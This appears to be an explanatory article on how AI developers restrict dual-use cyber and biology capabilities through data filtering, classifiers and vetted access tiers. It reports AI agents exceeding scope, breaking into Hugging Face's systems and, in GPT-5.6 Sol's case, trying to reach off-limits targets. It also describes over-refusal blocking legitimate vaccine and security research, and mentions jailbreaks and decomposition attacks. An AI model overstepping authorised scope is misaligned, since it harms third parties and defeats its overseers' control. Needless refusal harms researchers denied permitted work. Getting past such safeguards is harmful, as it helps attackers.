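# Licensing and tiered access for restricted AI capabilities: who decides, and what separate model variants cost

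## What does it mean to restrict an AI capability?

Restricting an AI capability means letting some people use it while withholding it from others. Developers and governments do this mostly with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Most examples come from cybersecurity and biology. Finding a flaw in a program helps both the engineer who repairs it and the intruder who breaks in through it, and knowledge of viruses can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. By 2026, leading AI companies were sorting customers into access tiers, which determine the capabilities each group can use.

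### The dual-use dilemma

A vaccine laboratory and an anonymous user might both ask a chatbot which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The laboratory needs the answer to choose what its vaccine should imitate. The anonymous user may be a student revising for an exam, or may want to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. The wording of the question is the same in each case and does not show who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, uses this question to illustrate a grey zone of requests whose harmfulness depends on who makes them and why.

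The dual-use dilemma is how a developer should handle that grey zone. Blocking the question turns away the vaccine laboratory (an over-refusal), while allowing it also helps people who intend harm (an under-refusal).

Over-refusals affect real laboratories. After a resurgence of Lassa fever, a viral disease, Nigeria's federal government called on researchers to develop vaccines. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a scientist whose laboratory shared that goal describes running into AI biology safeguards and asks whether models could "deduce a good intention". Models can't do this from the text alone, because anyone can claim to have good intentions.

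Under-refusals are harder to notice because each one looks harmless on its own. A chatbot will usually refuse to suggest ways to help a virus evade the immune system. But an attacker can use what researchers call a decomposition attack, splitting that request into mundane questions and combining the answers. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who concealed their locations and the purpose of their biology requests.

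Wybitul proposes using evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, a university affiliation or a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. The model would refuse grey-zone requests by default, and users could unlock a category of knowledge by showing the right credential. Where the developer already refuses, legitimate users lose nothing, because they can verify themselves or accept the refusal they would have had anyway. Stopping decomposition attacks burdens users more, because it puts a check in front of questions they could previously ask freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of queries. That average somewhat understates the burden, because the queries come disproportionately from people who work on pathogens. A virologist who couldn't get the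 credential would lose answers to far more than 0.85% of their queries.

### Four places to put a restriction

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a huge collection of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model learns general information from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on chosen data to make it better at some task or to change how it responds. Fine-tuning needs much less computing than pretraining.

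A restriction can work through what the model knows, how the developer trained it to behave, the filters around it, or limits on who may hold an account.

Developers usually restrict what a model knows through data filtering, which means removing documents on a subject, such as virology papers, before pretraining. They can also try to suppress knowledge afterward with further training, called unlearning, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current methods as often fragile and prone to side effects on other abilities. Filtering has practical problems too, because the datasets are enormous and the same document can be harmful in one context and useful in another. According to *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filtering also "produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities". Removing virology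 therefore takes it away from vaccine laboratories as well as anonymous users.

Refusal training instead changes the model's behaviour, by fine-tuning it to decline certain requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and users can sometimes get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the safeguards. The model can respond differently to a nurse and a would-be poisoner, but only on the basis of what they type.

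A safeguard classifier is a program, separate from the model, that screens prompts and outputs and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers broadly, and they caught most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, though they triggered on average in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic argued in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months.

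A developer can change what a filter blocks without retraining the main model. By the time of Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the safeguards let users look for software vulnerabilities while still blocking them from developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those vulnerabilities. But Wybitul points out that a filter has to run fast, so it is sometimes less capable than the model it guards, and attackers can exploit the gap.

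A developer can also restrict a capability by account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides this kind of restriction into a policy on uses and a policy on users. For uses, a laboratory might submit a statement of what it intends to do, much as universities already require for risky biological research. For users, the developer might ask for government identification, check lists of known terrorists and review the applicant's past queries. A trusted access programme vets users and then relaxes some safeguards for them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for example, offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, after reviewing factors such as their biosafety and security controls.

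Checking an account determines which filters or which model a person gets, but doesn't change the capability itself. In practice, developers restrict capabilities in several places at once. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions models should refuse, proposes one combination. It recommends removing one class of dangerous content from the pretraining data and refusing it to everyone except researchers who are testing the removal. Another class would be open to verified scientists under institutional oversight, with extra limits on the most dangerous pathogens even for them, and ordinary biology would stay open to everyone.

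All of this assumes that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Some developers instead release open weights, which anyone can download and run without an account or the developer's filters. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but further fine-tuning can undo it. Filtering the training data is the restriction most likely to last, because the model never learned the missing knowledge, although a determined user can try to teach it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already stored or reposted.

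### Capability profiles and least privilege

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use "capability" loosely to mean being able to do a given kind of task, and call any set of capabilities a capability profile. A profile belongs to a deployment, meaning a model as a particular group of users encounters it, so one model can have different profiles for different customers. In their formal version, every profile contains a general core and either includes or excludes each dual-use subject. With n dual-use subjects there are 2ⁿ possible profiles, so four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one specialised kind of programming) give 16.

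The usual way to decide which profile a user should have is the principle of least privilege, which comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out the principle, and NIST, the US standards agency, still uses it. One definition in NIST's *least privilege* entry limits users to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". A payroll clerk, for example, can open the salary records but can't change the mail server. By the same reasoning, a vaccine laboratory should get help with virology but not with breaking into computers. Anthropic planned its biology programme this way, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on.

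The analogy with file permissions is weaker than it looks, though. A salary file is a distinct object, so a computer can check exactly who has permission to open it. Virology has no clear boundary because it overlaps with immunology, cell biology and ordinary medicine. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Under least privilege, a developer should grant only what a task needs, but someone still has to work out what a biology task needs, without a list of files to consult.

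The idea of applying access control to AI goes back to the early 2020s, when the debate was mostly about whether researchers should publish their models or keep them secret. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed a middle option, in which people can use a model through an online service but don't get what they would need to copy or modify it. The early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web interface. The paper already suggested offering different tiers of access to different types of users.

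Credential checks for unlocking a capability came later. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discussed giving access to users such as certified cybersecurity experts, and called these proposals "currently hypothetical". Two years later, Anthropic was offering the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted, to selected organisations as Mythos 5.

### What a licence can cover

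In a trusted access programme, a company chooses its customers but doesn't license them, because a licence is an authority's permission to do something that is otherwise forbidden. The terms of use that come with downloaded software are also called a "licence", but in a different sense. People who propose licensing for AI may mean licensing the developer, the release or the user, so they can easily misunderstand one another.

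Licensing can apply to the developer, the release or the user, and medicine uses all three. A factory needs authorisation to make drugs, a new drug needs approval before it goes on sale, and a doctor needs a licence to prescribe it. If AI developers were licensed, a company would need permission to build or offer powerful models, which it would get by showing, for example, that it can protect its weights from theft. If releases were licensed, each new model would need approval before release, based on tests of that model. If users were licensed, a person or an institution would need a permit to use a restricted capability, whichever company provides it.

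Developer licences, model approvals and user licences serve different purposes. A licensed developer with an approved model still has to decide what to tell the anonymous user who asks about antibodies, unless the approval specifies who may see what. A user licence bears directly on that decision, but it works only where someone checks it before giving the user access to the model, so it does little to restrict the use of open weights.

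Licensing can also be de facto, meaning that developers need official approval in practice although no law requires it. A developer might hold back a model until officials are content with it because the consequences of defying them would be too severe. The effect on users can be much the same as under a formal licence, but there are no written criteria and no right of appeal.

There are still few formal rules on access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding regime for verifying who gets access to models, and describes customer checks by cloud and computing providers as inconsistent. The European Union requires developers of the general-purpose models it considers riskiest to evaluate them and report incidents, but these rules don't specify which customers should get access to virology capabilities. Shevlane suggests a middle course modeled on alcohol sales, where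 the government forbids sales to minors and shopkeepers check customers' ages.

### Two choices

A developer can give different users different capabilities by training several models or by putting safeguards on one. In the first approach, each tier gets a model variant, a version with its own weights, and the lower tiers use one that never learned the restricted material. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models the "gold standard" for access control, because an attacker can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. They also consider the cost prohibitive for the largest models, since each additional variant requires another training run and another model to keep in service. The second approach uses a gated model, which everyone shares but whose safeguards differ by user. It is far cheaper, and a developer can adjust it in an afternoon, but the model still contains the dangerous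 knowledge. Some researchers, including Roland and colleagues, are trying to get the benefits of separate models from a single training run.

The other choice is who draws up the list of users. So far, developers have mostly done this, and Shevlane acknowledges the objection that it concentrates power in companies that have a commercial interest in selling access and may answer to nobody for their decisions. Governments or independent bodies could set the standards instead.

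Whoever draws up a list of approved users needs a view of what the list is for. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, distinguishes between promoting access, managing it and denying it by default. Its candidates for access include both the strongest defenders and critical organisations with immature security. A list based only on proven competence would leave out those weaker organisations. Requiring credentials can also exclude whole countries. Wybitul warns that a certificate that isn't available everywhere could exclude legitimate researchers, and suggests that developers approve them by hand in the meantime.

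## How do the access tiers for cybersecurity work?

OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted security professionals more help than they give the public. OpenAI started with identity checks for a broad group and then added more permissive models, while Anthropic started with a short list of organisations and later opened applications to others.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot programme for security work, alongside a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The model refused plainly malicious requests, and classifiers monitored for suspicious activity, but these safeguards also hindered legitimate work. According to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), people who verified their identity faced fewer obstacles, and teams that needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI wanted defenders to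 have its models early because it expected many other capable models, including some with open weights, to become available soon.

In April OpenAI added higher tiers, the highest of which offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new model fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to do some things GPT-5.4 couldn't, such as analysing compiled software without its source code. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It preferred identity checks and other objective criteria because it didn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it still chose the criteria, and at first it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) nevertheless contrasted the programme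 with Anthropic's more restrictive one, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

By May, OpenAI had three access levels, all based on GPT-5.5, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The top level was for work such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points) and red teaming (imitating a real attacker more fully).

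| Level | Safeguards | Work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | General, programming and office work |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer refusals for verified defenders, but still blocks stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems | Reviewing code, ranking reported flaws, analysing malware, detecting intrusions, checking that a patch works |
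| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Most permissive, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, and testing attacks in controlled settings |

OpenAI published sample answers to show how the levels differ. The first request was for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw, which a defender could use to check a fix. Standard GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or declined it and offered safer help, such as a tool for checking whether the installed version is affected. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The next request was to run the attack against a live server. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tried it successfully on the practice server. The request did not show who owned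 the live server, so OpenAI was relying on its earlier vetting and on the user's agreement to attack only systems they had permission to test.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5. It wasn't meant to be much better at hacking, and OpenAI didn't expect it to do better on every cybersecurity test. It is a separate model variant, but it doesn't provide the security benefit that makes separate models attractive, because the public GPT-5.5 had much the same knowledge.

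In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, now part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks. Red members got a new specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests it answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as getting around a login, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5%, and the version for Blue members answered 2%. Blue membership instead helped with more clearly defensive tasks, such as malware analysis and checking patches.

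### Limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates its models' cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. A model is rated Critical, the highest level, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get this rating, as OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). In one expert-led assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

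At first, OpenAI gave Astra's full cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, which OpenAI wouldn't name. The version for everyone else refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI applies an even stricter policy to accounts it considers higher-risk. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

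OpenAI said in September that it would extend access for advanced security work to Daybreak Blue after the initial testing. By the end of November, it had done so only in part. Blue members whose organisation also had Red approval could get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, but other Blue members still had the standard safeguards. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red in every case, according to OpenAI's current list of tiers. Blue alone reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on its successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. A defender with only Blue access must therefore choose between a newer model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less.

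OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised cybersecurity model, on Astra and released it on 5 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). To use it, an organisation needs Daybreak Red approval and then a separate approval for this model. OpenAI trained the model to find and test exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

Training a model to stay within its scope matters because vetting a user doesn't stop the model from exceeding that user's instructions. During an earlier OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later recreated the conditions with decoy targets and without its usual safeguards intervening. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the off-limits targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

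### Can these models break into a real network?

In December 2026, three months after OpenAI restricted Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute published independent evidence of the restricted capabilities in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. It had stronger defences than the institute's earlier networks and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find.

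GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that the models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier networks. The first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

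The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 noted in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The results don't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company that is defending itself. Even Daybreak Red members get models with some safeguards, so their access doesn't quite match what the institute tested. But the test suggests that the safeguards are holding back a serious capability. At $168 a run, cost alone would deter few attackers. The institute said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

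### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure the world's most critical software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted them to have time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

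In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 for vetted organisations and Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, for the public. Fable 5's classifiers blocked dual-use security work and routed flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. US export controls took both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for a time soon after their release.

Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of use:

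- **Prohibited use** includes making ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. Anthropic thinks these abilities help attackers far more than defenders, so it aims to block every such request.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing and developing exploits. Security professionals do these things every day, and the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The classifiers can't establish that from a prompt, so Fable 5 blocks these requests too.
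- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Many of these requests get through, but the classifiers still block a large fraction.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and studying how known malware works. The classifiers should allow all of it, so any block is a mistake.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk and benign work. It sets the classifiers to stop any request that doesn't look clearly safe, and calls the probably harmless requests they catch the "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models, but had relaxed some of the limits on finding vulnerabilities by Fable 5.1.

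The line between high-risk and low-risk work also moves as other models improve. Anthropic's categories treat finding a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. Its draft scale for grading jailbreaks is similar. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. On this reasoning, withholding an ability that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little to stop them and keeps it from defenders.

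In August Anthropic gave more customers the results of Mythos 5 without letting them use the model directly. It put the model into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code and lists flaws with suggested fixes. A person must approve each fix. Customers can't prompt Mythos through the product, so they can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos into their products in the same way.

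The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same underlying model, and they perform almost identically outside restricted subjects. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on one test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gave vetted users a single level of reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. The table uses the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide.

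| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

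Red Team Access and Specialized Access allow much of the high-risk dual-use work that Fable 5 blocks. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids or transfers between banks. Operating a power grid doesn't qualify an organization on its own, because most operators need help with defence. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government, but is moving existing Glasswing members into it without a new review for current models.

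OpenAI had the more open programme in April, but that is no longer clearly the case. An independent researcher can apply to use Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards for defensive work, but can normally use GPT-6.2 Astra only with standard safeguards, because OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Daybreak Red.

### Applying for access

Suppose a small penetration testing firm wants Red Team Access to Anthropic's models. An administrator applies through an online portal, from the account the firm will use for the work. The firm gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and describes what it does. The administrator also provides personal details for an identity check.

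Next, the firm has to show that it does this kind of work. A well-known firm can point to an industry accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs public information about its services and a recent client reference, or a redacted contract or test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

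The firm must also vouch for its own security. For Red Team Access, this includes background checks, devices that the firm controls, and a login method that a fake website can't capture. The login matters because anyone who stole a vetted account would also get its relaxed safeguards. OpenAI also requires individuals who join Daybreak Blue to register a physical security key, and it turns off password sign-in for their accounts. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

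Data retention may be harder for a testing firm to accept, because its prompts could describe flaws that its clients haven't fixed. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption can use the programme with zero data retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would run automated checks on data held in the customer's own infrastructure. Customers who join the programme through Google's cloud service must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention with Daybreak approval, so customers have to arrange it separately.

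A decision on Red Team Access should take two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access gets that while it waits. Anthropic may turn a firm down because it can't confirm who the firm is, or because a government might force the firm to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected firm can apply again after seven days.

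Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns on the new access for a particular workspace or group of staff. The administrator can add only people from the team named in the application. If the firm goes over the limit of 75 people, every workspace loses access until the firm is back within the limit. OpenAI also leaves Daybreak off by default. In its Codex coding app, an approved user has to turn on reduced refusals before making a request.

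The firm works on clients' systems, but it still can't use its new access there, because by default the programme covers only a firm's own code, products and infrastructure. To use the model for clients, the firm needs a further approval for a "managed service", in which its staff run the model and clients receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. It isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

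In every tier, Anthropic still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request that states a malicious purpose. The biology safeguards also stay on. The remaining cyber classifiers can block permitted work by mistake, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the firm's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

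## How do the access tiers for biology work?

Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on for everyone in its cybersecurity programme, so approval for cybersecurity work doesn't help a virologist. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run separate programmes for the life sciences, mainly for organisations. OpenAI considers both what an applicant wants to study and how it supervises its staff.

### OpenAI's programmes

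In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework. It also switched on stronger safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and it now offers several ways to get past them.

Existing institutional customers can apply for OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program through their account representative. If approved, they get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with making weapons and monitors for abuse.

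Trusted Access for Biology also accepts organisations that aren't yet customers, and lets them use OpenAI's general models for biological research. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the person applying must have a verifiable identity and position in the organisation, and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission. Acceptable purposes include developing vaccines, analysing genomes, public health work and supervised teaching, but an organisation may use its access only for the activities in its approved application.

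Much of the agreement concerns insider risk, the danger that a trusted employee will misuse their access. OpenAI requires applicants to attest to controls such as a channel for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. They must also name a person to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. An organisation that suspects someone has misused its access must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its own discretion, without a refund.

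Organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology model apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for life science research. OpenAI's *GPT‑Rosalind* describes how the model can compare possible drug targets, show how a mutation might change a protein, and plan experiments. The model also troubleshoots laboratory protocols, which would help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus as much as it helps a researcher whose experiment keeps failing.

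Through Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI gives free use of GPT-Rosalind to teams working on defences against outbreaks and biological attacks, such as early warning systems and models of how a disease spreads. Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups and small or mid-sized companies in any country can apply. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* requires applicants to describe their team, project, budget, biosecurity precautions and access controls. Although access to the model is restricted, OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results, so teams will sometimes have to judge which results are safe to publish.

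The first participants include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also announces access for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, and selected US government and allied agencies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is using OpenAI's tools in its work on drugs and vaccines against emerging threats.

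### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

The biology classifiers on Anthropic's public model, Fable 5.1, block harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than those Anthropic launched with Fable 5. This change helps medical students much more than professional researchers, because Fable 5.1 still sends questions about life science research and development to the weaker Opus models.

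The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the programme and enrol the first participants. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only US organisations had access, but Anthropic said it was working with the government to add more in the US and abroad. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's launch announcement described the intended users as vetted professionals but, unlike OpenAI's application form, didn't list the evidence they would need.

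Protein design is one example of what these researchers gain. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body, so an early step in developing such a drug is to design a "binder", a protein that attaches to that target. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders for 12 targets and sent them to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly half of the binders worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field.

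Anthropic's less restricted models also have some of this ability. On a later binder design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. So for this kind of work, the benefit of joining the programme may depend more on how often Opus's safeguards would have interfered than on getting a better model.

Participants also give up some privacy. Mythos data is retained for 30 days by default, which could worry a drug company whose prompts describe unpatented compounds. Anthropic makes an exception for cyber customers who already have zero data retention, but mentions none for life scientists.

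### Specialised biological tools

Biological AI tools, like chatbots, could help someone engineer a pathogen. They learn from data such as protein sequences and genomes to make predictions or propose new designs. Academic groups make many of these tools and often publish the code, training data and weights so that other scientists can check and build on the work. Anyone can then run the tools without applying for access.

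*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes restricting only the riskier tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the voluntary framework in January after interviews with tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

A developer starts by estimating the tool's risk, ideally before training it. Carter and Butchello list ways that people could misuse eight kinds of tool. Someone might use a protein engineering tool to make a toxin more harmful, for example, or a genome design tool to help a pathogen escape detection. The developer considers how far the tool could help with any of these, and then looks for three features that would raise the risk:

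- It learned from new experimental data that isn't publicly available.
- It can produce working designs very different from anything in nature.
- It works across many kinds of organism.

A proper assessment would also consider who might misuse the tool and what else they would need. Many developers lack both the expertise and the money for such an assessment, so the list is partly a substitute for one.

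The result is one of four risk levels, which determines who can access the tool. The rules for downloading the whole model differ from the rules for using it through an API, a connection to a copy running on someone else's computers.

| Risk level | Example | Who can download it | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
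| 2. Low | Trained on genomes or proteins from across nature, but with no experiments to validate it | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs versions of a common gene therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

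Above the lowest level, using a tool through an API requires the same checks as downloading a tool one level lower. The API host can watch for unusual requests and keep the tool's safeguards in place, whereas someone with the weights can remove the safeguards and pass the tool on. For levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello recommend terms of use that forbid further sharing, or a protected system where people can work with the weights but can't export them.

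The examples show how much judgement goes into assigning a level. The level 2 model covers far more of biology than the gene therapy tool at level 3, but nobody has confirmed in a laboratory that its outputs work. If a later experiment did confirm them, the developer might want to move the model up a level, but many people could already have the weights by then.

Each tier requires stronger proof of legitimacy. An "identifiable, legitimate" user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. Someone who must also show a reason for access might have a video call or present government identification, then point to publications or conference talks to show they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the host would check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

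Some companies already do something similar, though often partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an online service, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

Developers could run these checks themselves, but a university group whose students leave every few years may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system. Carter and Butchello therefore want shared platforms to host the tools and vet users. A funder or research coalition could run one for scientists it already knows, which would make the detailed checks for levels 3 and 4 easier. CEPI has committed to creating a platform for its own tools. An independent platform might suit the many lower-risk tools better, because users could compare them in one place.

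US national laboratories have the computers, lawyers and staff for this work, but some foreign scientists might have trouble using a platform run by the US government. One person interviewed for the framework also warned that scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

Academic incentives also favour open publication. Most journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available. Carter and Butchello ask funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access responsibly, which would at least keep the more cautious groups from being worse off for their caution.

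### Which biology questions should a model refuse?

Companies that vet biologists also have to decide which answers to give only to those who pass. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built *BioTIER* to help them decide. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and divided them into three sets.

*Catastrophe Avoidance* has 249 prompts on the most dangerous subjects, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or evade the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio wants developers to leave this material out of training data and have models refuse it to almost everyone. *Biomedical DURC* (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts about work that could be misused but that scientists need, including general methods for engineering viruses and measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. SecureBio would give verified scientists access to this material, with limits on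 questions about select agents, the pathogens that US rules control most tightly. The remaining 144 prompts, *Related Biology*, are safe to answer for everyone. Some are deliberately close to restricted subjects, such as general questions about biosafety or the history of bioweapons.

SecureBio put these prompts to 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. It tested the publicly available versions, so the right response to both dangerous sets was to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. But Sonnet 4.6 also answered the smallest share of the safe questions, 76.3%, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the safe questions that it and Claude Opus 4.7 refused were borderline.

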